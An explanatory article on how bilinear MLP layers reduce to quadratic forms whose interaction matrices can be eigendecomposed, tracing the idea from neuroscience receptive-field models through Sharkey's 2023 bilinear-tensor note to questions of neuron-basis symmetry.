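# Eigendecomposition of the quadratic interaction matrices in bilinear MLP layers

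## Bilinear layers and quadratic forms

A bilinear layer is a neural network layer that multiplies its input by two matrices separately, then multiplies the two results entry by entry. It is a simplified version of the gated layers in most current large language models. The entrywise multiplication is its only nonlinear step, so each output is a quadratic polynomial in the inputs. A symmetric matrix, computed from the layer's weights, contains all the polynomial's coefficients. The matrix's eigenvectors are input directions, and each eigenvalue gives the sign and strength of its direction's contribution to the output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use this eigendecomposition to analyze a layer without running it on any data.

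### MLP layers and their activation functions

A language model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, which it revises in a series of layers. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately, with the same weights at every position. MLP layers typically hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, according to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026).

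Leaving out constant offsets, a standard MLP layer computes

f(x) = P σ(Wx).

The matrix W maps x to a longer vector, the element-wise activation function σ transforms each entry of Wx separately, and the matrix P maps the result back to the original size. ReLU, for example, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero; GELU is a similar but smooth function. Without σ, the two matrices would combine into a single matrix, PW, and a stack of such layers could compute only linear functions.

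Each entry of the long list is a neuron. Breslow (2026), in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention*, writes the layer as a sum over neurons, in which neuron h has an input direction w_h (a row of W) and an output direction p_h (a column of P):

f(x) = Σ_h σ(w_h·x) p_h.

In this form the weights look easy to read: measure how far the input points along w_h, apply σ, add that much of p_h. The trouble starts when one wants to know how two or more inputs together produce an output. GELU has the power series

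GELU(z) = z/2 + (z² − z⁴/6 + z⁶/40 − …)/√(2π),

and with z = w_h·x the fourth-order term alone contains a product for every choice of four inputs. An input vector of 512 numbers, a modest size, has 131,328 distinct pairwise products (squares included) and about 2.9 billion fourfold ones, and the series goes on from there. ReLU has no such series around zero. A ReLU layer is piecewise linear: it acts as one matrix for inputs that switch on a certain set of neurons and as a different matrix for inputs that switch on another set.

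Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, describes the same obstacle by treating σ as multiplying each entry of Wx by a factor, which for ReLU is 1 when the entry is positive and 0 otherwise. Knowing these factors would explain why the layer produces one output rather than another. But in general the only way to find them is to run the layer on the input and compare the values before and after σ, so the explanation is circular. Sharkey concludes that a standard MLP layer builds its outputs through all-to-all interactions between inputs, which do not seem to decompose into smaller parts.

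An element-wise function also ties the analysis to individual neurons. Rotating the vector Wx, applying σ and rotating back would in general make the layer compute a different function, so the neurons form a *privileged basis* for the space. But many neurons don't stand for just one thing. In interpretability research, a *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents as a direction in its activation space. Networks appear to represent more features than they have neurons by letting these directions overlap. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is *polysemantic*, and its weights reflect a mixture of those features.

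### Gated linear units and the bilinear layer

A gated linear unit, or GLU, has two input matrices where the standard MLP layer has one. It computes

GLU(x) = P((Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx)),

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. One list acts as a gate on the other. Dauphin and colleagues introduced the design in 2016 with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, as the activation function. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, then tried several other functions inside transformers. SwiGLU, the version with the smooth function z·sigmoid(z), became the usual choice, and *Prox* (2026) lists Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral among the models that use it.

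The bilinear layer is a gated linear unit without its activation function:

f(x) = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)).

Hidden neuron h in a bilinear layer computes the product of two dot products, (w_h·x)(v_h·x), where w_h and v_h are rows of W and V. Dauphin and colleagues had already suggested this version and credited it to a 2007 paper on language models by Mnih and Hinton. The product is linear in each factor, hence the name, but both factors come from the same x, so the layer is quadratic in x. Doubling the input quadruples the output, and reversing the sign of every input leaves the output unchanged.

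Without σ, the neuron's output also stays the same if we swap w_h and v_h, or double one and halve the other. Breslow shows that applying an activation function to one factor breaks the first symmetry and, for functions like the one in SwiGLU, the second as well.

How closely a bilinear layer resembles the gated layers used in practice depends on the activation function. Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*, expands a gated neuron with ReLU and finds that it is quadratic where the gate is open and zero elsewhere. The layer is therefore piecewise quadratic, just as a ReLU layer is piecewise linear, while a bilinear layer is the same quadratic for every input.

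Layers often also have constant offsets, or biases. The hidden neurons are then the entries of (Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c), which expands into the quadratic part, a linear part and a constant. Appending a fixed 1 to the input vector turns all three into pairwise products, so the quadratic treatment still applies. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) does this throughout.

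Using bilinear layers for their interpretability seems to sacrifice little performance. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, trained language models of about 500 million parameters to the same loss and found bilinear and SwiGLU layers basically equal. Earlier comparisons gave similar results. With parameters and computation matched, Shazeer measured a log-perplexity (lower is better) of 1.648 for bilinear layers, 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.677 for plain ReLU. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small models on children's stories and got a loss of 1.337 for bilinear layers, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU given the same amount of data and 1.336 given the same training time. None of these experiments were at the scale of the largest models, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues leave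 open whether networks built entirely from such parts, attention included, can match the best standard ones. In Riggs's first runs, on smaller models, the variants with bilinear parts did much worse. Riggs suspects the cause was training settings that others had tuned for ordinary attention at that size.

### Quadratic forms and their matrices

A quadratic form is a polynomial whose terms all have degree two. With two variables, an example is

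2x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂².

One can store its coefficients in a square matrix Q and write the form as xᵀQx:

Q = [ 2 1 ; 1 2 ] (first row 2, 1; second row 1, 2).

The diagonal entries are the coefficients of the squared terms. The coefficient of the mixed term x₁x₂ is 2, the sum of the two off-diagonal entries, which are both 1. An uneven split, such as 2 and 0, would give the same polynomial, but the even split makes the matrix symmetric (unchanged when reflected across the diagonal). Each quadratic form has exactly one symmetric matrix.

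Every hidden neuron of a bilinear layer is a quadratic form, because (w_h·x)(v_h·x) expands into a sum of pairwise products of inputs. The output along any direction u is a weighted sum of hidden neurons, so it is also a quadratic form, and its symmetric matrix is called the interaction matrix. Up to a factor of two, this matrix is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output, and Belrose and Rigg (2025) describe it this way in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*.

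With 512 inputs, an interaction matrix has 131,328 pairwise coefficients. No standard MLP layer offers such a finite and exact list, but it is too long to read entry by entry, and eigenvectors give a shorter description of the matrix.

Most vectors change direction when a matrix multiplies them. The matrix above sends (1, 0) to (2, 1). It sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), however, which is the same direction at three times the length, and it leaves (1, −1) as it was. Directions that survive in this way are the eigenvectors of the matrix, and the factors by which it stretches them, here 3 and 1, are the eigenvalues. Now measure the input along these two directions, with s = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and t = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. The form becomes

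3s² + t².

The mixed term has gone, and the coefficients are the eigenvalues.

This works for every symmetric matrix of real numbers, whatever its size. According to the spectral theorem, such a matrix has a full set of eigenvectors q₁, q₂, … at right angles to each other, and all its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are real. With eigenvectors of length one,

Q = Σᵢ λᵢ qᵢqᵢᵀ, and so xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (qᵢ·x)².

To evaluate the quadratic form, we square the input's component along each eigenvector, multiply by the eigenvalue, and add up the results. No term involves more than one eigenvector, so a layer with 512 inputs needs at most 512 squares for a given output, and fewer if some eigenvalues are zero. This decomposition isn't guaranteed for a matrix that isn't symmetric, because its eigenvalues can be complex and its eigenvectors need not be perpendicular.

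### What the signs of the eigenvalues mean

The signs of the eigenvalues determine the shape of the function. Its level sets show this shape. They are the curves on which the form has a constant value, like contour lines on a map. The table shows variations on the earlier example, first with a stronger mixed term and then with all the signs reversed. The eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1) in every case.

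| Form | Eigenvalue for (1, 1) | Eigenvalue for (1, −1) | Level sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂² | 3 | 1 | Ellipses, at positive values |
| 2x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + 2x₂² | 4 | 0 | Pairs of parallel lines, at positive values |
| 2x₁² + 6x₁x₂ + 2x₂² | 5 | −1 | Hyperbolas, at positive and negative values |
| −2x₁² − 2x₁x₂ − 2x₂² | −3 | −1 | Ellipses, at negative values |

With two positive eigenvalues, the function is a bowl. Its contour at the value c is an ellipse whose axes lie along the eigenvectors, and the half-axis along qᵢ has length √(c/λᵢ). The function rises faster along the eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue, so the ellipse is shorter in that direction. With two negative eigenvalues, the bowl is upside down. If one eigenvalue is positive and the other is zero, the function is a trough, and moving along the eigenvector with eigenvalue zero doesn't change the output.

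When the eigenvalues have mixed signs, the output surface is a saddle. In the third row of the table, moving away from the origin along (1, 1) raises the output, while moving along (1, −1) lowers it. The contours are hyperbolas that open along the first direction at positive values and along the second at negative values. At zero, the contour is a pair of crossing lines where the two contributions cancel. A single hidden neuron usually gives a saddle too. For example, the product x₁x₂ has eigenvalues ½ and −½ with the same two eigenvectors.

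The same picture holds in hundreds of dimensions, with ellipsoids and hyperboloids in place of the curves. Among inputs of length one, the eigenvectors with the highest and lowest eigenvalues still produce the highest and lowest outputs, respectively, which gives "the direction that drives an output" an exact meaning. Because the dot product is squared, negating an input leaves the output unchanged.

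### Reading a layer from its weights

The quadratic form depends on the output direction, and some directions have a clear meaning. A language model or classifier computes a score, called the logit, for each possible token or class by taking the dot product of its final vector with the *unembedding vector* for that token or class. In a digit classifier with a single bilinear layer before this step, the quadratic form for the unembedding vector of the digit 5 gives the layer's contribution to the logit for "5".

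No such labels exist deeper inside a large network, and researchers usually get their directions from a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network that they train to rewrite each recorded activation of the first as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions respond to something that people can recognize. Pearce and colleagues point out that the technique describes which features are present in an activation but not how the weights of the preceding layer formed them. It also depends on its training data, so it can miss a mechanism that those data never activate.

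Bilinear layers may make it possible to read from the weights alone which input directions drive a given output. In the algebraic sense, the spectral theorem guarantees a complete and exact answer for any output direction. Whether the eigenvectors are also features, meaning things the network represents and a person could recognize, is an empirical question. The theorem makes the eigenvectors perpendicular, so they cannot all match features that overlap. Pearce and colleagues state that nothing guarantees that an eigenvector responds to only one thing.

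## Before 2023: eigenvectors of quadratic models in neuroscience

Neuroscientists described quadratic functions by their eigenvectors decades before anyone did this with the weights of an MLP layer. They wanted to know what a neuron in the visual or auditory system responds to. A single linear filter describes some neurons fairly well. The filter is a list of weights, one for each point of the stimulus, and its dot product with the stimulus determines how strongly the neuron fires. Other neurons respond equally to a pattern and to its negative. A linear filter alone can't reproduce this, and the simplest fix is to square its output.

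### The energy model

The standard example is the complex cell, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex (V1), where the cortex begins to process signals from the eyes. A complex cell responds to an edge or bar with a particular orientation. Its response depends little on where the bar lies within the cell's patch of the visual field or whether the bar is light or dark. *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion* (Adelson and Bergen, 1985) explained how simple parts could produce this behavior.

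Their model squares the outputs of two linear filters and adds them. Both filters are wave patterns that fade out away from the center, and they differ only in that one wave is a quarter of a cycle ahead of the other. When a striped pattern drifts past, the output of each filter swings between positive and negative. If one output is A cos φ, where φ is the current position of the stripes, the other is A sin φ, so the sum of their squares stays at A² as the stripes move. Squaring also makes the result the same for a black bar as for a white one.

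Adelson and Bergen write about filters and frequencies, not matrices, but the translation is short. With a and b for the two filters, the energy is

E(x) = (a·x)² + (b·x)² = xᵀ(aaᵀ + bbᵀ)x,

so the interaction matrix is Q = aaᵀ + bbᵀ. One filter is symmetric about its center and the other antisymmetric, which makes them perpendicular, and they have nearly the same length ℓ. It follows that Qa = ℓ²a and Qb = ℓ²b, while Q sends every vector perpendicular to both filters to zero. The energy model is therefore a quadratic form with two equal positive eigenvalues and no others except zeros. Its contours in the plane of a and b are circles, and drifting stripes carry the input around one of them. Since the eigenvalues are equal, any two perpendicular directions in that plane would serve as eigenvectors just as well.

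To tell rightward from leftward motion, Adelson and Bergen compute one energy for each direction and subtract. They build the filters from four simpler ones, with outputs A, A′, B and B′, and the difference of the energies is

(A + B′)² + (A′ − B)² − (A − B′)² − (A′ + B)² = 4(AB′ − A′B).

Apart from the factor of 4, the right-hand side is a version of an older model that Hassenstein and Reichardt developed for insects, in which the visual system delays the signal from one point and multiplies it by the signal from a neighboring point. A bilinear layer could compute the right-hand side with two hidden neurons, one for each product. The matrix of this quadratic form has two positive and two negative eigenvalues if the four filters are linearly independent.

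### Spike-triggered covariance

Adelson and Bergen chose their filters by hand. An experimenter recording from a real neuron has only the stimuli and the times of the neuron's spikes (its electrical pulses). Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck estimate in *Features and dimensions* that a motion-sensitive neuron in a fly has access to at least 50 points in time from at least two points in space, so each stimulus is a list of at least 100 numbers. If the neuron followed the insect model above, only four combinations of those numbers would matter. The experimenter has to find such combinations from the stimuli and spike times.

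Spike-triggered covariance, which goes back to work by the same two researchers in 1988, does this with eigenvectors. Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues, in *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, describe the procedure:

1. Show the animal a stimulus that varies at random, and record the spikes. For each spike, save the stretch of stimulus that came just before it as a vector s.
2. Average the saved vectors. For a neuron with one ordinary linear filter, this average recovers the filter. For an ideal complex cell it is close to zero, because s and −s are equally likely to cause a spike and cancel each other.
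3. Compute the covariance matrix C of the saved vectors. Along any direction u of length one, their variance is uᵀCu, which is itself a quadratic form.
4. Find the eigenvectors of C and compare each eigenvalue with the variance of all the stimuli, spike or no spike, which the experimenter has made equal in every direction.

An eigenvalue above that common variance corresponds to an excitatory direction. Stimuli with a large component along it, positive or negative, cause more spikes, so they are overrepresented among the saved vectors. An eigenvalue below the common variance corresponds to a suppressive direction, along which large components make spikes rarer. The variance is unchanged along directions that don't affect the neuron.

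One can check this against the quadratic form directly. Suppose the stimuli are Gaussian (they follow the bell curve) with variance 1 in every direction, and the neuron's firing rate is exactly sᵀQs + c. A short calculation with fourth moments then gives

C = I + (2/r̄)Q,

where I is the identity matrix and r̄ is the mean firing rate. C and Q have the same eigenvectors, and an eigenvalue of C lies above or below 1 according to the sign of the corresponding eigenvalue of Q. For the energy model the eigenvalues of C are 2, 2, and then 1 for every other direction. (A firing rate can't be negative, so with suppressive directions the formula is only approximate.)

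In practice, the eigenvalues that should equal 1 are never exactly 1. Schwartz and colleagues simulated an ideal complex cell that fired 4,298 spikes in response to 50,000 stimuli of 48 numbers each. Two eigenvalues were clearly separate from the rest, which decreased gradually from above 1 to below it. To decide which eigenvalues corresponded to real directions, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time shifting the spike times randomly relative to the stimulus to destroy any relation between the two. They counted an eigenvalue as significant if it fell outside the range of eigenvalues from the shifted data. They then removed its direction and tested the remaining ones in the same way.

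Schwartz and colleagues use the eigenvectors only to find a small subspace, and then measure how the firing rate varies inside it, so the method doesn't assume that the neuron is quadratic. This matters when one signal divides another, because a sum or difference of squares can't express division. For the same reason, "excitatory" and "suppressive" are rough labels for a net effect on the variance, and the same filter can be both.

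### Recordings from monkeys

Rust, Schwartz and colleagues (2005), in *Spatiotemporal Elements of Macaque V1 Receptive Fields*, applied the method to 59 neurons in the primary visual cortex of anesthetized macaques. Of these, 41 were complex cells and 18 were simple cells. Unlike complex cells, simple cells respond to the exact position and contrast of a pattern, and the textbook model describes them with one filter. The stimulus was a row of 8 to 32 adjacent bars, aligned with the cell's preferred orientation, and each bar turned black or white at random every 10 milliseconds. The saved stretches covered 16 frames, so a stimulus could have up to 512 dimensions. Recordings lasted 15 to 80 minutes, and the analysis includes only cells with at least 50 spikes per dimension. These cells averaged 229 spikes per dimension, or about 55,000 in total.

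Many of the complex cells had more filters than the energy model predicts, which is two excitatory filters and no suppressive ones. One typical complex cell had seven of each. Its excitatory filters were tuned to one direction of motion, and most of its suppressive filters were tuned to the opposite direction. Every simple cell had between one and three excitatory filters in addition to its spike-triggered average, and 41 of the 59 cells had suppressive filters.

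In the paper's most convincing test of whether the extra filters are real, the experimenters played the filters back to the neuron as movies. For the typical complex cell, the energy model predicts only a weak response to the sixth excitatory filter, but the cell responded robustly, as the full model predicted. Touryan and colleagues had earlier found only two excitatory filters in most complex cells of cats, and no suppressive ones. Rust and colleagues think they probably found more because they recorded more spikes, and they treat their own counts as lower bounds. So the number of significant eigenvectors depends partly on how long the experimenter recorded.

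The measured firing rates also partly support a quadratic description. When the researchers plotted the rate against the outputs of two excitatory filters from the covariance analysis, or of two suppressive ones, the contours were ellipses with their axes along the filters, as expected for a weighted sum of squares whose eigenvalues have the same sign. But when excitatory and suppressive signals combined, suppression mostly divided the excitatory signal instead of subtracting from it, which a quadratic form with some negative eigenvalues would not reproduce.

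Rust and colleagues warn against interpreting the filters as parts of the brain's circuitry. They simulated a complex cell made of five pairs of filters with the same shape but slightly different positions. The covariance analysis returned a strong pair at the center and weaker pairs that were strongest at the edges. These filters were much like those recovered from real cells but very different from the ones used in the simulation. The analysis had found the right subspace but described it with perpendicular axes.

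### The best stimulus and its neighborhood

Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, start from a quadratic function that is already known and ask how to interpret it. "Inhomogeneous" means that the function has a linear part and a constant as well:

g(x) = xᵀQx + f·x + c.

(They put a factor of ½ before the first term, which doubles their eigenvalues.) Their examples are 50 such functions that slow feature analysis learned from sequences of 16-by-16-pixel natural images. This algorithm finds functions that change as slowly as possible over time, and many of the functions it learned here behave like complex cells.

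Physiologists often characterize a neuron by the stimulus that excites it most. A quadratic function can grow without limit, so Berkes and Wiskott fix the length of the input at r, usually the average length of the training inputs, and look for the maximum of g on that sphere. At the maximum, the gradient of g must point straight out of the sphere. This gives the condition 2Qx + f = 2mx for some number m, and therefore, in terms of the eigenvectors,

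x = Σᵢ (qᵢ·f) / (2(m − λᵢ)) qᵢ.

m must be at least the top eigenvalue λ₁. The length of x shrinks steadily as m grows above λ₁, so a simple search finds the m at which the length is r. The solution points along f when r is very small, because the linear part dominates, and its direction approaches the top eigenvector as r becomes very large. Without a linear part, the solution points along the top eigenvector at every r.

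A neuron's tolerance for changes is often as informative as its favorite stimulus. The obvious way to study it is to look for changes to the input that leave the output the same, but Berkes and Wiskott show that this doesn't work. At an ordinary point on the sphere there are far too many such changes, a whole surface with only two dimensions fewer than the input space, and most have no simple interpretation. At the maximum there are normally none, because every step lowers the output. So they look for the directions in which the output falls most slowly from its maximum. Without a linear part, these turn out to be the remaining eigenvectors in order. Moving from the best stimulus toward qᵢ by an angle α changes the quadratic part to

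r²(λ₁ cos²α + λᵢ sin²α),

which barely falls if λᵢ is close to λ₁.

In one of the learned functions, the two largest eigenvalues are 6.56 and 6.54 on the paper's scale. The first eigenvector is a striped patch, and the second is the same patch with the stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle, so the algorithm learned something close to the energy model without anyone building it in. Moving from the first patch to the second leaves the output at 99.6% of its maximum. Moving from the first patch in another direction tilts the stripes, and the output drops below 80% of its maximum after 55 degrees. The eigenvectors with the two lowest eigenvalues have stripes at right angles to the preferred ones, and these patterns inhibit the unit.

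### Why not read the eigenvectors one by one?

Two studies from 2003, by Hashimoto and by Bartsch and Obermayer, displayed the eigenvectors of quadratic forms learned from natural images as "relevant features" and discarded some that looked unstructured. Berkes and Wiskott object that only the eigenvectors with the highest and lowest eigenvalues can be read as stimuli. They argue that the others represent changes to the best stimulus and should be viewed after being added to it. In one example, an eigenvector-like direction looks like noise by itself but bends the stripes of the best stimulus into a curve when added to it. Hashimoto was puzzled by an eigenvector that showed the preferred pattern at a slightly different angle. Berkes and Wiskott suggest that it might encode a tolerance for rotation.

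The objection concerns how to interpret individual eigenvectors. Each one contributes its own term λᵢ(qᵢ·x)² to the output, whether or not it looks like anything recognizable. But if an input typically excites several eigenvectors at once, a picture of one of them may not resemble any input the neuron or network receives.

Berkes and Wiskott point out that even the best stimulus can mislead, because it may lie in a region where real inputs are rare, in which case other stimuli account for most of the function's activity. They also caution against dropping the linear part without checking that it is small. It was small in most of their learned functions, but recordings from the gerbil's ear include neurons with both linear and quadratic parts. Finally, they show that scaling each excitatory eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue, then rotating the scaled vectors among themselves,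 gives a different set of filters that computes exactly the same function.

Sometimes it takes many eigenvectors to describe a neuron's response to a single property of the stimulus. *Maximally Informative "Stimulus Energies" in the Analysis of Neural Responses* (Rajan and Bialek, 2013) considers an auditory neuron that responds to the power of a sound within a narrow band of frequencies. If the neuron averages that power over a short time, the covariance analysis gives two eigenvectors, a pair like Adelson and Bergen's. If it averages over a longer time, the analysis gives many eigenvectors, which are shifted copies of one filter. Rajan and Bialek therefore treat the whole quadratic form as the feature, which they call a stimulus energy, and fit its matrix by maximizing the information that the stimulus energy carries about the spikes. This method also doesn't require Gaussian stimuli.

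### Estimated and exact matrices

For a recorded neuron, the matrix is always an estimate. A matrix with 512 dimensions has more than twice as many distinct entries as the average number of spikes Rust and colleagues collected per cell. According to Schwartz and colleagues, the error in a filter shrinks only with the square root of the number of spikes per dimension. The choice of stimuli can also distort the result. Rust and colleagues used black and white bars because Gaussian stimuli drove the cells too weakly, and then had to correct for false suppressive directions that such bars can create. Black and white stimuli also can't show how a neuron responds to color.

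A bilinear layer has none of these problems, because its interaction matrices are computed directly from the weights, so a small eigenvalue needs no significance test. The coefficients of Berkes and Wiskott's learned functions also came directly from the algorithm, so the difficulties they describe in interpreting eigenvectors one by one don't come from noisy data.

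## 2023: the layer as one tensor, and what becomes of the neurons

In May 2023, in a short technical note with no experiments, Lee Sharkey proposed bilinear layers to interpretability researchers as something they could analyze with ordinary algebra. Sharkey was motivated by the concern that a network with overlapping features might represent exponentially more features than it has neurons, too many for anyone to list. He borrows Chris Olah's analogy to a computer program, which has far too many possible inputs to go through one by one but which a person can still understand by reading the code. For a layer, the code would be the rule by which it builds output features from input features.

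### The bilinear tensor

Hidden neuron h multiplies two weighted sums of the same inputs. Expanding the product gives

(Σᵢ W_hi xᵢ)(Σⱼ V_hj xⱼ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ W_hi V_hj xᵢxⱼ.

The coefficient of xᵢxⱼ for neuron h is therefore

B_hij = W_hi V_hj.

These coefficients form a third-order tensor with one index for the neuron and two for the inputs. Fixing the neuron index h leaves the matrix w_h v_hᵀ.

Sharkey mostly works with this version, which stops at the hidden neurons. The layer's output is a weighted sum of neurons, so we can fold the matrix P into the tensor as well:

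B_kij = Σ_h P_kh W_hi V_hj, and f(x)_k = Σᵢ Σⱼ B_kij xᵢxⱼ.

From here on, B means this folded tensor. Summing over the hidden neurons removes the index h, so the remaining indices refer only to the layer's outputs and inputs. To get the interaction matrix for an output direction u, we multiply each slice B_k by u_k, add up the slices and symmetrize the result.

The tensor is much larger than the weights that define it. One of the language models that Pearce and colleagues trained has 512 inputs and outputs per layer and 2,048 hidden neurons. Each layer's three weight matrices have about 3.1 million entries in total, while B has 134 million. B does not need to be stored in full, because the interaction matrix for one output direction has only 262,144 entries and can be computed directly from W, V and P.

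### A sum over pairs of features

Suppose the input is a combination of features, x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each d is a direction and each a is the amount of that feature present. The output along u is then

Σₘ aₘ² dₘᵀQdₘ + 2 Σ_{m<n} aₘaₙ dₘᵀQdₙ.

Each feature contributes one term by itself and one with each of the other features. The sparse autoencoders of Pearce and colleagues describe each activation with 30 features, which makes 465 terms for any output direction. The coefficient for a pair doesn't depend on the rest of the input, so one can study the pairs separately and add up the results.

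A ReLU layer's output can't generally be written as a sum over pairs of features. For example, three features might have dot products of 1, 1 and −1 with a ReLU neuron's input weights. The third feature alone gives an output of 0, and adding it to either of the others lowers the output from 1 to 0. Adding it to both together lowers the output from 2 to ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, whereas a sum over pairs would lower it by 2, to 0. Because the neuron's output can't go below zero, the effect of one feature depends on all the others at once.

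Sharkey distinguishes three degrees of nonlinearity on this basis. In a linear layer, features don't interact. A bilinear layer is "additively pairwise nonlinear", and a standard MLP layer is fully nonlinear.

This doesn't fully determine how much each feature contributed, because the term for a pair depends on both features and any division of it between them is a convention. The result also covers only one layer. A second bilinear layer multiplies pairs of the first layer's outputs, which produces products of four input features.

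Sharkey also applied the pairwise sum to a whole transformer with one attention layer and one bilinear MLP layer. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues had written transformers as a sum of separate paths from input tokens to output logits, but they had left out MLP layers because of the activation function. The expansion can include a bilinear layer. The MLP layer's input is the current token's own vector plus whatever each attention head has brought from other positions. The layer's output therefore splits into terms for the current token with itself, for the current token with each head, and for each pair of heads. The formula takes the attention patterns as given and doesn't explain them, and they are still a complicated function of the tokens.

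### What Sharkey proposed to do with the tensor

Sharkey suggests three ways to begin and describes all of them as speculative. One is to look at the largest coefficients of B and ask how they affect features that often occur together. Another is a higher-order singular value decomposition, which extracts the strongest components of a tensor.

Sharkey's remaining proposal treats Vx in the hidden layer (Wx) ⊙ (Vx) as a mixture of "default" output features, which Wx modifies by scaling each coordinate. These scaling factors are a linear function of the input, so we can ask which input features change which defaults, whereas the corresponding factors in a ReLU layer are zeros and ones that we can find only by running the layer. For each input feature, Sharkey would rank the default features by how much it changes them, then concentrate on pairs of features that tend to occur together, where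 one activates a default feature and the other changes it.

Someone still has to choose the default features. Sharkey considers the singular vectors of V but prefers independent component analysis, which would make the method depend on data because it looks for statistically independent directions in recorded values of Vx. The ranking also fails for input features that W maps to zero. Multiplying by zero erases every default feature, so an input feature with no influence on the modifier seems to change everything. A variant in one of Sharkey's footnotes fixes this by adding 1 to every entry of Wx and keeping the original entries small, so that "no modification" means multiplying by one.

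A more basic difficulty is that the distinction between defaults and modifiers depends only on how each neuron's two factors are labeled. Swapping w_h and v_h in any neuron leaves the function unchanged, so one could swap them in half the neurons and get different default features for the same layer.

Eigenvectors don't appear in the note. Nor does Sharkey symmetrize the tensor, which one would want to do before looking for them.

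### Is the neuron basis still privileged?

The neurons of a standard MLP layer form a privileged basis. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) counts this among the main obstacles to interpretation because it prevents researchers from switching to a basis of features or working easily with combinations of neurons.

A small example shows why rotation fails. Suppose two ReLU neurons receive the values (1, −1), so their outputs are (1, 0). If we rotate the input values by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the rotation has changed the function. According to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), the activation function fixes the privileged basis in this sense, because few linear maps give the same result whether they are applied before or after it.

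In a bilinear layer, a combination of neurons is as easy to analyze as a single neuron, since both are quadratic forms. After folding in P, we can choose any output direction and use any coordinates for the input without referring to neurons. The input and output spaces may still have natural coordinates, such as the pixels of an image and the classes of a classifier.

It would be wrong, however, to conclude that the hidden neurons are arbitrary axes that one can rotate at will. The element-wise product depends on them just as an activation function does. Suppose W gives two neurons the values a₁ and a₂, and V gives them b₁ and b₂, so their outputs are a₁b₁ and a₂b₂. If we rotate both pairs by 45 degrees before multiplying, the outputs become

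½(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂) and ½(a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂).

Their sum is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, but no combination of them gives a₁b₁ alone. The rotation is harmless only if the layer's output depends on just the sum, which happens when both neurons write to the same output direction. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues likewise count the element-wise product among the operations that single out a basis.

The table lists the changes that leave the function the same for any weights. In the SwiGLU column, v_h belongs to the gate, the factor inside the activation function.

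| Change | ReLU layer | SwiGLU layer | Bilinear layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the neurons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rescale a neuron's weights | w_h and p_h, by a positive factor and its inverse | w_h and p_h, by any nonzero factor and its inverse | w_h, v_h and p_h, by any three factors whose product is 1 |
| Swap w_h and v_h | Not applicable | No | Yes |
| Rotate the hidden layer | No | No | No |

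*Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) shows that reordering the neurons of any gated layer leaves its output unchanged, as long as the rows of W and V and the columns of P move together. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the rescaling for the ungated factor. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that the gate in SwiGLU can't be rescaled this way. A bilinear layer therefore has somewhat more freedom than a SwiGLU layer, but still far less than a free choice of basis.

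### One neuron or two

Particular layers can have far more freedom than the table allows. Consider a layer with two inputs and a single output,

f(x) = x₁² − x₂² = (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂).

Two neurons can compute this, if one squares x₁, the other squares x₂, and P subtracts the results. One neuron is also enough, with w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1). The two-neuron layer has the matrix

[ 1 0 ; 0 −1 ],

and the one-neuron layer has

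w vᵀ = [ 1 −1 ; 1 −1 ].

The two off-diagonal entries of the second matrix cancel, since they multiply x₁x₂ and x₂x₁. Symmetrizing it gives the first matrix.

There are infinitely many other solutions with two neurons. For example,

f(x) = ((5x₁ + 3x₂)² − (3x₁ + 5x₂)²)/16

is the same function again, although neither neuron resembles the earlier ones. Someone who inspected the neurons of these three layers would describe three different mechanisms. Adelson and Bergen's motion detector contains the same ambiguity: one can build it from four squared filters or from two products.

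The symmetric matrix does determine the minimum number of neurons. A neuron's symmetric matrix has at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue, so an output whose interaction matrix has p positive and n negative eigenvalues needs at least max(p, n) neurons. That many are enough, because we can pair positive terms with negative ones, use one neuron to compute each pair as a product, as above, and use one neuron for each square left over.

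Given this ambiguity, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues require that a comparison of networks not depend on whether one neuron or many implement a mechanism. They prove that two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetrized tensors are equal, and they measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between these tensors.

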